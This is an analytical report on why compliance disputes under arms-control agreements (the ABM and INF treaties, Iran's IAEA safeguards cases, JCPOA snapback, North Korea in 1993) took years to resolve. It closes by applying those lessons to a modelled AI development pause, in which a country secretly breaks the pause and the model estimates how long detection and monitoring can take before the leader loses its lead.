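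Borrell would not confirm that the 15-day period had started, VOA reported. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, officials told reporters it was unclear when the period should begin because Iran had not formally recognised the process.

On 4 February Borrell reportedly said he would "continuously postpone" the deadline because the aim was to keep the JCPOA alive, not to start a process to end it. In July 2020 Iran lodged a complaint against the E3. Borrell extended that deadline too, and said pandemic travel restrictions had so far prevented a regular meeting of the Commission.

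The E3 had good reasons to avoid the next stages. If they had notified the Security Council in 2020, the United States could have vetoed the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. The E3 could then have saved the deal only by withdrawing their complaint within 30 days. They also could not have used snapback to impose a limited penalty, because it restored all the old resolutions at once. Iran would probably have responded by abandoning the commitments it still observed. When they complained, the E3 said they were not joining the American "maximum pressure" campaign, and they warned against adding a nuclear crisis to the region's other tensions.

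The remaining participants were also more tolerant of Iran's breaches than the negotiators had expected, because the United States had left first.

Curtis and Lincy suggested in February 2020 that the E3 might lose patience if Iran reduced its cooperation with inspectors. Iran later did so, but the E3 still did not go to the Council. They took part in talks on restoring the deal in 2020 and 2021, and continued to wait after those talks failed.

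### The American attempt of August 2020

The United States tried to trigger snapback on 20 August 2020, 27 months after leaving the JCPOA. One likely reason for the timing was that a UN arms embargo on Iran was due to expire that October, and snapback would have preserved it.

The United States argued that it could start snapback because Resolution 2231 named it among the "JCPOA participants" and gave every participant state that right. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), the American government argued that leaving the JCPOA, a non-binding political arrangement, could not have changed its rights under the resolution.

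The E3 replied that the United States had stopped being a participant on 8 May 2018, so its notification was "incapable of having legal effect" (E3, 2020, *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers*). Borrell (2020), in *Iran/US*, agreed and pointed out that the United States had taken no part in JCPOA activities since its exit. When the 30 days ran out, the United States announced that the sanctions had returned. The E3 and the EU disregarded the announcement.

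The wording gave the American argument some support, because the resolution had no provision for removing a country from its list. But it would have been strange to let a government enforce an agreement it had publicly abandoned. The resolution appointed nobody to decide whether a country was entitled to use snapback, so snapback was automatic only if other governments accepted that country's right to use it.

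### From a year to less than a week

While the first stage of the procedure stood still, Iran's nuclear breakout time shrank from at least a year to less than a week.

The JCPOA had kept breakout time long by capping the number of working centrifuges and limiting Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to no more than 3.67%. More centrifuges would let Iran enrich faster, and a larger stock of partly enriched uranium would leave it less enrichment to do, because most of the work of reaching weapons grade is done at low levels of enrichment.

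American officials gave a series of public estimates:

| Date | Estimated breakout time | Who gave the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Three or four months | Antony Blinken, nominee for secretary of state, to the Senate |
| February 2023 | About 12 days | Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, to the House of Representatives |
| July 2024 | One or two weeks | Blinken, as secretary of state |
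| May 2025 | Probably less than one week | Defense Intelligence Agency |

Breakout time clearly declined overall, but these figures are not precise enough to show that it really lengthened between 2023 and 2024. They also do not mean that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

In January 2021, Iran would have needed longer to break out than the full 65-day snapback procedure would have taken. By February 2023, its breakout time was shorter than the 30-day Council stage alone. If Iran had then rushed to produce weapons-grade uranium, it could have finished before the sanctions returned, let alone affected its economy. From then on, snapback could only deter a breakout or punish one.

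It is less clear that earlier sanctions would have kept breakout time long. Iran had said it would stop complying if sanctions returned, so it might have expanded enrichment sooner. But the E3's restraint did not prevent the expansion either. When they triggered snapback, they said Iran's enriched uranium stockpile was 48 times the JCPOA limit.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. IAEA inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The 12-day campaign, which the United States joined, destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

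Iran said it had moved its uranium enriched to 60% after the first Israeli strikes, and American officials said they did not know where all of it was. Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, thought it was most likely in an underground facility at Isfahan. The facility was too deep for American bombs to reach, but strikes on its entrance had blocked access to the material.

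The strikes appear to have stopped enrichment, which the E3 had not achieved in more than five years of diplomacy. They also made breakout time almost impossible to estimate, because an estimate depends on how many centrifuges work and how much uranium is available, and nobody outside Iran could verify either after June 2025.

### Why the E3 acted in August 2025

For most of the period, the E3 lost little of their power over Iran by postponing snapback for another month. They could still use it later, and because they could use it only once, the threat was probably worth more to them than the sanctions. But the option expired on 18 October 2025. If the E3 had not completed the process by then, they would have lost both the threat and the sanctions, and any new UN sanctions would have needed a resolution that Russia or China could veto.

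The Council stage took 30 days, so the last safe date for a notification was 17 September. The E3 sent theirs on 28 August, 20 days earlier. *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the E3 had said for weeks that they would act at the end of August unless negotiations and inspections resumed. They may also have wanted to finish in September because Russia was due to take over the Council's presidency in October.

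Their other reasons for waiting had also weakened by then. Iran was breaking nearly all of the JCPOA's main limits, so little of the agreement was left to save. In 2020 the E3 had feared that the United States would take control of the process and restore sanctions they did not want, but in 2025 they were willing to restore the sanctions themselves. Secretary of State Marco Rubio welcomed the decision.

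In July 2025 the E3 offered a one-time extension of the snapback deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, complied with its safeguards obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. European and Iranian diplomats met in Geneva on 25 August but failed to agree. The next day Iran announced that inspectors were back in the country and could visit the Bushehr power reactor, but this did not satisfy the E3.

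Iran also threatened to leave the NPT if the sanctions returned. Manouchehr Mottaki, a member of parliament, said the legislature needed "only 24 hours" to approve the steps. Withdrawal would then have taken three months under the treaty.

### Thirty days in the Council

The E3 said they would keep negotiating during the 30 days. *Europeans Launch UN Sanctions Process on Iran, Letter Says* (Irish, Hafezi and Nichols, 2025) reported that the E3 might defer the sanctions if Iran made commitments on its nuclear programme before the end of September.

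On 8 September, South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, reportedly completed a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. The next day Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and the IAEA's Grossi agreed in Cairo on arrangements for new inspections, though they described the agreement somewhat differently. The Europeans objected that it gave no dates for visits to the bombed sites.

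The Council voted on the draft on 19 September. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it, and a resolution needs nine votes to pass, so the United States, Britain and France did not need their vetoes to block it. On 26 September the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months.

Each side blamed the other for the failed talks. The E3 said that Iran "did not engage seriously" with their offer. Araghchi said that Iran and France had made progress on a possible extension, but that France could not get American approval for it.

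The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September (00:00 GMT on 28 September), the time Resolution 2231 had prescribed. Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions* (2025) reproduces the time from the E3's statement.

| Date | Event | Days from the E3's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2018 | United States leaves the JCPOA | 616 before |
| 5 January 2020 | Iran drops its limit on centrifuge numbers | 9 before |
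| 14 January 2020 | E3 refer Iran to the Joint Commission | 0 |
| 24 January 2020 | Borrell extends the first stage | 10 |
| 20 August 2020 | United States tries to trigger snapback | 219 |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel begins bombing Iran's nuclear sites | 1,977 |
| 28 August 2025 | E3 notify the Security Council | 2,053 |
| 19 September 2025 | Council rejects continued sanctions relief | 2,075 |
| 28 September 2025 | UN sanctions return | 2,084 |

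The stages before the Council took 2,053 days, about 59 times the 35 days the deal allowed. The participants could extend those stages by agreement and had an interest in doing so. In the Council stage, delay could help Iran only if Iran satisfied the E3 or its supporters found nine votes and avoided a Western veto.

### The dispute over the E3's right to act

Iran raised three legal objections in Araghchi's letters to the UN, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* (2025).

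Araghchi argued first that the E3 had in effect withdrawn from the JCPOA through their policies and so had lost the right to use snapback. Russia and China also denied that the E3 had legal standing. The E3 had made a similar argument against the United States in 2020, but the United States had announced its exit and stopped attending meetings, while the E3 had never announced an exit. Few complaints would be possible if participants lost the right to complain whenever they failed to deliver everything they had promised.

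Iran's second objection was that the E3 had not completed the JCPOA's own dispute steps. A letter circulated by the United Nations (2025) also argued that the process had to begin with a referral under the agreement. The E3 answered that they had invoked the dispute procedure in 2020 and then taken part in the talks to restore the deal.

This was probably Iran's best argument, because the 2020 complaint had stalled in the Joint Commission's open-ended first stage. But Resolution 2231, the legally binding text, did not make the earlier steps a condition for snapback. It is also hard to blame the E3 alone for leaving the first stage unfinished, because Borrell had said the participants agreed to extend it, and Iran had not formally recognised the process.

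Araghchi's third point was that the Israeli and American attacks had changed circumstances so much that the old resolutions no longer applied. The attacks could not explain Iran's breaches over the previous six years, which made up much of the E3's case. Resolution 2231 also made no exception for changed circumstances, although the Council could have voted to keep the sanctions lifted for that reason.

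No court ruled on any of this. Anadolu reported that after 18 October 2025 Russia also claimed that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the Council had therefore finished with the Iranian nuclear issue. Under its own terms, the resolution would not expire if snapback had already taken effect, so Russia's claim holds only if the E3's snapback was invalid.

### Sanctions without monitors

The restored UN measures freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals with Iran, penalise work on its ballistic missiles and prohibit it from enriching uranium. The EU announced on the first day that it would reimpose these measures and its own nuclear sanctions without delay. bne IntelliNews reported that Iran's currency had fallen to a record low of more than 1.1 million rials to the dollar.

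Russia and China have treated the sanctions as void and used their positions in the Council to obstruct enforcement. Snapback was supposed to bring back a sanctions committee and an independent panel of experts to report violations. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed members for the panel, but the Council could appoint them only by consensus and never did. Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* on 10 September that the two countries were also resisting efforts to revive the committee.

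A week later, Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate for another year. Eleven countries voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The mandate was due to expire on 26 September, so the panel ended without ever having members.

Snapback had therefore protected the sanctions from a veto, but it had not protected the means of enforcing them. An American diplomat, Jennifer Locetta, told the Council that without the panel it lost its main source of impartial reporting on violations. She accused Russia and China of trying to suppress evidence of their own dealings with Iran.

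Governments that support the sanctions can still enforce them within their own jurisdictions. They might also set up a monitoring group outside the UN, as they did after Russia vetoed the expert panel on North Korea in March 2024. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) mentioned a possible team of France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Such a team could publish violations but could not compel Russia or China to act on them.

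### Iran's programme since the sanctions returned

The sanctions have not brought Iran back into compliance. President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would stay in the NPT, but his government announced it would suspend the Cairo arrangement with the IAEA. Iran demanded that any new deal recognise its enrichment programme, while the United States insisted that Iran dismantle the programme.

A new war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor. By September the fighting had reached a stalemate. The wars make it impossible to isolate the sanctions' effect on Iran's nuclear decisions, especially since American sanctions had been in force since 2018.

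Ynet's Hebrew edition (2026) reported in August that specialists still believed Iran could build a bomb in less than a year. That estimate includes the time needed to make the weapon as well as the uranium, so it is not comparable with the earlier breakout figures.

Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites in November 2026, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Inspectors have also never seen the Isfahan enrichment plant they had planned to visit on the day the bombing began. In a confidential report that November, the IAEA told governments it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

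## Where the years went in the four disputes

The table below shows how many months each stage of the four disputes took. Iran's safeguards dispute has two rows because the IAEA Board made two findings. An asterisk marks a figure that depends on an uncertain date.

| Dispute | Onset to detection | Detection to accusation | Accusation to formal finding | Finding to outcome | Total | Procedural minimum | Did the violation end? |
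|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 24–30* | Under 1 | 19 | 63, to the start of dismantling | 106–112* | 6 months to withdraw | Yes |
| 9M729 missile | About 40* | About 18* | 14 | 61, to the end of the treaty | About 133* | 6 months to withdraw | No |
| Iran's safeguards, 2002–2006 | About 250* | 10 | 27 | 15, to UN sanctions | About 300* | About 2 weeks to reach the Security Council | In part |
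| Iran's safeguards, 2019–2026 | 0* | 12–17* | 60 | 15, to the report to the Security Council | 87–92* | About 2 weeks to reach the Security Council | No |
| Snapback | 0 | About 6* | 67 | 1, to the return of sanctions | About 74* | 65 days, or perhaps 30 | No |

In the earlier row on Iran's safeguards, the accusation is the IAEA's first critical report, in June 2003. In the row for 2019 to 2026, it is the Board's first resolution on the undeclared sites, in June 2020. That row counts only Iran's failure to cooperate with inspectors, because the undeclared work itself was about two decades older. Nobody made a formal finding under the JCPOA, so the last row uses the nearest equivalent, the E3's notification to the Security Council.

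The least certain figure is the 250 months for which Iran's early experiments went undetected. That count ends with the exposure of Natanz, but some governments suspected Iran about a decade earlier. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay 2015) reports that several governments had briefed the agency on possible undeclared work in Iran since the early 1990s.

The four disputes lasted between 42 and 82 months from the accusation, and the agreements' rules accounted for very little of that time. The six months' notice required to leave the ABM and INF treaties was 7% or 8% of the time those disputes took. The 65 days required by the JCPOA were 3%. The IAEA Statute sets no minimum, so the two weeks in the table are an estimate.

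One rule did encourage delay, though it didn't specify a length of time. As the Arms Control Association points out, safeguards agreements require the Board to give an accused state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board. A state that offers some new information before each meeting can argue that it deserves more time.

Quicker decisions could not have shortened the time before detection. If the United States had given notice of withdrawal on the day its satellite photographed the Krasnoyarsk radar, the ABM Treaty would still have bound it until 30 to 36 months after construction began.

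### Five causes of delay

The ABM and INF treaties had only consultative commissions, which could not decide a case. This did little to slow the formal findings, because the United States made them alone. The lack of a body that could rule mattered more afterwards, because neither the Soviet nor the Russian government had to accept an American finding. In both disputes, more than five years passed between the finding and the outcome.

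The IAEA Board had the power to decide, but it was no faster. It took 27 months to make its first finding against Iran and 60 months to make its second. The Arms Control Association says this is because governors prefer consensus and dislike reporting a fellow member, and because some want to keep a case away from an unpredictable Security Council. Consensus has also become harder to reach. Findlay compared the Board's votes on Iraq in 1991, North Korea in 1993, Iran in 2005 and Syria in 2011, and found that support for a finding fell with each one.

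Secret evidence caused delay mainly in the 9M729 dispute. Podvig and Woolf believe the United States had convincing proof of the violation. It showed this proof to some NATO allies but never to Russia or the public. The Obama administration also seems to have wanted Russia to admit the violation, even as an accident, before discussing how to correct it. Russia could refuse by saying it did not know what it was accused of.

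Secrecy can also delay the accusation itself. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, said the United States should not raise questions there that were trivial or that would endanger intelligence sources and methods. Officials decided on other questions case by case. The IAEA had a related problem with Iran. It had received private briefings for years, but Findlay writes that it could act in 2002 because the new allegations were specific and public.

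In the Iranian disputes, governments delayed mainly to keep a bargaining tool. The E3 kept referral in reserve as a threat in 2003, and did the same with snapback after 2020. The Board also held off on referral in November 2005, two months after its first finding, when Russia offered to enrich uranium for Iran in a joint venture on Russian territory. Iran rejected the offer and in January 2006 began removing IAEA seals from centrifuge equipment. The Board voted to report Iran the following month. Moscow also delayed to bargain in the 1980s, when it tried to trade the Krasnoyarsk radar for American concessions.

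Some officials feared that a firm response would destroy the agreement they were trying to enforce. ElBaradei's report of November 2003 described Iran's "breaches" and left out the word "non-compliance", which the United States wanted him to use because it could trigger a referral. The agency's lawyers had told him that the two terms meant the same thing and that the choice was his. According to Findlay, ElBaradei worried that Iran would leave the NPT if the agency pressed too hard, as North Korea had done that January. The invasion of Iraq in March had also left him wary of giving any government a pretext for war.

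American senators had discussed this fear in 1979, while considering SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the Senate never approved. Senator John Glenn doubted that an administration that had spent millions of dollars promoting the treaty would want to report major violations soon afterwards. Sidney Graybeal, Buchheim's predecessor, disagreed. He said an agreement would last only if its supporters raised problems early, and warned that "if you let that set and fester, it will become a boil". In 2014, two other senators asked whether the Obama administration had done what Glenn feared and kept quiet about the 9M729 to protect New START. Graybeal's advice might not have saved the INF Treaty, since Russia had wanted to leave it for years.

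The remaining cause was that the violation often seemed to pose no urgent danger, as with the Krasnoyarsk radar and, in Mattis's view, the 9M729. Governments therefore had time for a long argument. This was partly by design, because the treaties had no means of enforcement and negotiators normally made them robust enough to leave time for a response, as Podvig and Woolf explain. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that he had high but not perfect confidence that the United States would get some sign if the Soviet Union deployed a militarily meaningful force of missiles banned by the INF Treaty for any length of time.

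The slow response to Iran's later breaches is harder to explain this way. In February 2023, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at about 12 days, yet the E3 waited another 30 months to notify the Security Council. They may have been reassured that Iran would need months more to build a weapon, or that there was no sign it had decided to build one.

### Slow institutions or unhurried governments

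The delays can support two different forecasts. One is that institutions would be slow again, however great the danger, because boards look for consensus, allies consult each other, and an accused state takes advantage of every pause. The E3's inaction as Iran's breakout time shrank supports this forecast, as does the Board's 15-month wait to report Iran after June 2025.

The other forecast is that governments would move much faster under a real deadline, because they took years over these disputes only when they could safely wait. The best evidence for this is the end of the snapback dispute, when the E3 completed the process 20 days before their right to use it expired, after postponing it for more than five years. The drafters had set the expiry date in 2015, before anyone knew how the dispute would stand when the date came, so the E3 could not have chosen it to suit a decision they had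 already made. The 60-day ultimatum to Russia in 2018 is weaker evidence, because Trump had already announced that the United States would leave the treaty.

Internal records could help decide between the forecasts by showing whether officials asked for quick action and met an obstacle, or never asked. The few available records differ. When Reagan's advisers debated the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1988, no agency proposed suspending any part of the ABM Treaty, so no procedure was stopping them. In 2003, the United States did ask for quick action on Iran. John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, wrote in his memoirs that he had hoped the Board would refer Iran to the Security Council in June or, failing that, in September. Other governments on the Board preferred to wait.

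A better test would compare how one institution handled an urgent case and a less urgent one. Both cases would take about as long if the institution set the pace, but the urgent one would go much faster if governments did. The IAEA Board's 1993 finding against North Korea comes closest to such a comparison.

### North Korea in 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. By July 1992 inspectors had found that their samples did not fit this account. Director General Hans Blix later told the Security Council, in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), that the declared plutonium and the declared waste were "like two gloves which don't match". The analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, but it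 could not show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

The missing waste was the best clue, because waste is much harder to hide than plutonium. Inspectors suspected two sites at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre. In September 1992 North Korean officials let them into a building at one of the sites and said it had only one storey. Satellite pictures taken during its construction showed another floor below, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, workers had covered what looked like a waste store with earth and planted trees on it.

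Blix spent the autumn trying to arrange an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept than a formal demand. When this failed, he requested a special inspection, which the safeguards agreement allowed when a state had provided inadequate information. The agency had never demanded one at an undeclared site. The dates below come from the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) and *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

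| Date | Event | Days from the formal request |
|---|---|---|
| July 1992 | Inspectors find inconsistencies | About 7 months before |
| 9 February 1993 | Blix requests a special inspection | 0 |
| 15 February | North Korea replies without accepting | 6 |
| 25 February | Board calls for access and asks Blix to report within a month | 16 |
| 12 March | North Korea announces that it will leave the NPT | 31 |
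| 1 April | Board finds non-compliance and votes to report it to the Security Council | 51 |
| 11 May | Security Council calls on North Korea to comply | 91 |

The Board made its finding about six weeks after North Korea failed to accept the inspection, and only about nine months after the first inconsistencies. It voted to report the case in the same resolution. In the later Iranian disputes, that vote came 133 days after the finding in the first and 454 days after it in the second.

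Several things besides urgency helped the Board move quickly. It did not have to establish how much plutonium North Korea had hidden, because refusing access was itself a violation. It also saw persuasive evidence in satellite pictures that the United States shared at a closed meeting on 22 February. According to Findlay, this was the first time the Board had seen a government's intelligence. North Korea's ambassador called the pictures fake. The governors were also unusually united, and adopted the February and March resolutions without a vote. Laura Rockwood, an IAEA lawyer, told Findlay that in the agency's earliest cases members had generally accepted that a violation had occurred and that the Council should know. They disagreed on both points in Iran's case.

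The case therefore shows that the Board can act within weeks, but not that urgency alone would make it do so.

The quick finding did not stop the programme. The Security Council imposed no sanctions in 1993. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from working out whether it had diverted material earlier. It left the IAEA that June. In October it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium facilities in return for new power reactors, and inspectors monitored the freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. The freeze was a gain, but it came from direct negotiations 18 months after the finding.

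The Board reported North Korea again in February 2003, a month after it had left the NPT. Eight weeks later, the Council expressed "concern". North Korea carried out a nuclear test on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later, more than 13 years after the Board's original finding.

So the Council could act quickly, but it waited for an unmistakable event, and the expulsion of inspectors had not been enough. Similarly, the E3 let Iran's breakout time fall from months to days and acted only when they were about to lose snapback. Both cases suggest that governments speed up more readily for a fixed date or a dramatic event than for a danger that grows gradually. This supports the forecast that governments would move faster under a real deadline, provided they recognise it before it passes.

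### The disputes that ended quickly

The four disputes are well documented partly because they were long. Short disputes leave fewer records and attract fewer historians, so averaging the famous cases will overstate how long disputes usually last.

The IAEA's record includes several shorter cases. Findlay counts eight cases since 1991 that led to special reports to the Board or the Security Council. Three of them, in Romania, South Korea and Egypt, needed only one report each.

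Romania's case took about ten weeks. In late April 1992 the country's new government asked for an inspection because it had discovered that the previous regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. Inspectors confirmed this in early May. The Board dealt with the matter on 17 June, and on 2 July Blix wrote to ask the UN Secretary-General to pass the report to the Security Council for information only.

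South Korea admitted in August 2004 that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. Inspectors then learned of other undeclared experiments going back to about 1979. The Board had finished with the case by the end of November, without finding South Korea in non-compliance.

Libya had a far more serious programme, with enrichment equipment and nuclear weapon designs. It announced in December 2003 that it would give up the programme, and four months later the Security Council welcomed its progress.

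These cases were short mainly because the accused governments cooperated. Romania's new leaders wanted to discredit their predecessors, according to ElBaradei, and Libya had already negotiated with Britain and the United States for months. The short cases are therefore little help in estimating how long a dispute would last with a government that wanted to keep what it had built, and the long disputes are a better sample for that.

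The short disputes are also much longer when counted from the start of the violation. Romania's plutonium work had gone unreported for seven years, and South Korea's earliest experiments for about 25. Some of Egypt's undeclared work was up to 40 years old when agency staff found clues to it in scientific publications. Adding more short disputes to the sample would therefore lower the average time from accusation to outcome, but perhaps not the average time from the start of a violation to its detection.

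Leniency sometimes shortened a dispute. The IAEA's Board settled South Korea's case gently, although Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department at the time, thought the country had clearly been in non-compliance and that the Board had set "an unfortunate precedent". South Korea had refused requests to visit a laser research centre in 2002 and 2003, before it admitted anything. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* argues that Iran later tried to exploit the inconsistent treatment of such cases. The Board's leniency towards South Korea may therefore have helped to prolong the dispute with Iran.

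The consultative commissions settled other questions with little public record. The Standing Consultative Commission had held 15 sessions by September 1979, and its rules kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Buchheim called it a "silent service". One of its cases concerned the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence missile. The United States had declared, without Soviet agreement, that the ABM Treaty allowed air-defence radars to monitor safety and take measurements at test ranges. Soviet officials then cited this statement to defend their use of the SA-5 radar. The two sides later clarified the matter, but the published testimony does not give a date for each stage.

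The settlement over the RS-24 missile is easier to date, because Podvig and Woolf's account shows that the START commission had recorded it by 5 December 2007, less than a year after the missile's first test. It came quickly because the United States chose not to object, even though the matter was not trivial.

### Agreements with no oversight

Other violations may be missing from the record because nobody was responsible for looking for them. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. Nearly 40% had no oversight of any kind, not even a forum for raising concerns. The rest provided for consultation, self-reporting by states, or independent verification. States made 17 new agreements with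 independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

These figures come from a two-day research event, and the categories are somewhat loose. For example, the study classes the INF Treaty and START as independent inspection, although the parties inspected each other under both treaties. But the large share of agreements with no oversight makes the four disputes look unusual, because all four arose under agreements that gave the parties somewhere to take a complaint. A violation of an agreement without such a forum could easily last longer, or never become a dispute.

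Better verification did not guarantee a quick resolution either. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same event, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. The score combines six features, including how deeply inspectors can look, how independent they are, and whether a state can delay or refuse an inspection. START scored highest, at about 59, followed by its successor New START, the INF Treaty at 54 and the JCPOA at 49. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system, scored 19.

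Two of the four highest-scoring agreements thus produced disputes that lasted more than five years from the first complaint. The INF Treaty's score is too high for this comparison, because its inspections had ended 12 years before the United States complained about the 9M729. The JCPOA's inspectors were still working in January 2020, but Iran had announced its own breaches, so better inspections would not have helped the E3 decide how to respond.

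The study also found that agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. Its measure of automatic triggers covers inspections but not penalties, so it cannot show how many agreements have a rule like snapback, or whether such rules usually make governments respond sooner.

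## How fast a violator of an AI agreement might gain a decisive lead

Governments could argue for years over a radar or a missile because neither was about to change the balance of power. The time available to argue over a violation of an AI agreement depends on breakout time, which here means the time a violator would need to gain a decisive lead. No agreement to limit advanced AI exists, so nobody has measured breakout time. All estimates come from models or scenarios, and they range from a few months to more than ten years.

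### What breakout time depends on

A violator's compute limits how many experiments its researchers can run and how large a model they can train. Under most proposed agreements, inspectors would watch the large data centres, so a secret project could use only the chips its government had hidden from them. A government that left the agreement openly could use all its chips.

How soon a violator takes the lead also depends on how far behind it starts. A country that is level with its rival takes the lead as soon as it starts cheating, but one that is six months behind must catch up first.

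A follower can save time by reading what the leader publishes and trying to steal the rest. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China may want to steal algorithms, training know-how, chips or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Lohn said China had little motive until recently, but the leading models now give their owners an advantage in cybersecurity. Anthropic had also kept its Mythos model from general use, so China could find out what the model could do only by stealing it. A thief who obtained a leader's weights would close the gap at once, but would still need chips to run the model and improve on it.

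Finally, AI systems can speed up AI research. A violator whose AI can already do most of its engineers' work will advance faster than one that relies on people, even if both have the same chips.

### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

Gan's model, published in November 2026, combines these factors. In it, two countries agree to pause AI development for 36 months when one is six months ahead of the other. The leader has just built an "Automated Coder", a system that automates the engineering side of AI research. Both countries stop trying to build more capable systems but continue their safety research. The follower then secretly resumes development.

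The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so its contribution shrinks as the gap narrows. It supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but near the end the follower relies almost entirely on its own research, which runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. As a result, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing.

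If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, its catch-up time would be

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

where *G* is the gap, *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. In the full model *a* rises over time, so Gan calculates the catch-up time numerically.

As before, detection and response together must take less time than breakout. In the model, the leader keeps its lead only if

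*D* + *ℓ* < *T*

where *D* is the detection delay, before anyone discovers the secret project, and *ℓ* is the implementation delay, before the leader restarts its own development. The full condition also allows for the end of the pause. If the pause has only four months left, the leader will restart in four months whether or not anyone has noticed the cheating, so the follower cannot catch up first.

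### Why the response window shrinks

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling the compute used for research doubles its speed, so research capacity doubles every year. The gap between the two countries' AI systems stays the same, but a secret project that starts later has more chips.

| When the secret project starts | Months it needs to catch up |
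|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12.00 |
| Month 6 | 10.25 |
| Month 12 | 8.61 |
| Month 18 | 7.10 |
| Month 24 | 5.74 |

A fixed time limit for detecting violations would therefore become inadequate as the pause went on. If inspectors could be relied on to discover a secret project within ten months, and the leader could restart immediately once they did, the leader would be safe from a project begun at the start of the pause. But a follower that began one a year later would overtake the leader about six weeks before the ten months were up.

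Inspectors could work faster, but this would cost more. Gan estimates how much monitoring the countries would pay for by treating the pause as a game with invented payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if inspectors catch it in time. With these numbers, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating no better than complying. But at that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

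A shorter window makes even a 32% chance of detection harder to achieve. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race, so it will pay no more than that for monitoring. At the assumed price, 1.5 buys enough monitoring to detect a violation in 18 months on average. The chance of detection then reaches 32% only if the window is at least 6.89 months long, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but they would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

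Small delays in responding shorten the agreement considerably. If the leader needs one month to restart, the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two months, the limit moves to month 10.9. The limit would also fall to month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months instead of every six. Halving the price of monitoring would extend the limit to month 31.8, while doubling the price would make the agreement not worth starting.

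The countries could also extend the agreement by promising to do equal amounts of safety research and letting inspectors check that they do. This would make compliance safer, and therefore more valuable, without slowing a secret project. In Gan's example, it moves the limit to month 25.5.

### Rivals that are closer together

A better-equipped follower would catch up much sooner. If it had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months if it broke the pause at the start, 2.4 months if it did so after one year, and 1.2 months if it did so after two. These figures assume that it learns nothing from the leader, so leaks would shorten them. Deterring such a rival takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for this at the assumed price of monitoring, so the agreement could not start, but it could at half that price.

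When two countries are level, a violator takes the lead immediately, so Gan instead defines success in the model as gaining a decisive lead, measured in months of full-speed progress. If a six-month lead is decisive, the countries would never find an agreement worth the cost of monitoring. If the lead must be twelve months, they could sustain an agreement until month 12.4.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses to a proposed pause, mentions one commentator's view that China might accept equality with the United States in AI but would not sign an agreement that kept it behind. Letting China catch up first might make an agreement possible, but the United States would then lose its head start in responding to a violation.

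### Which numbers are assumed

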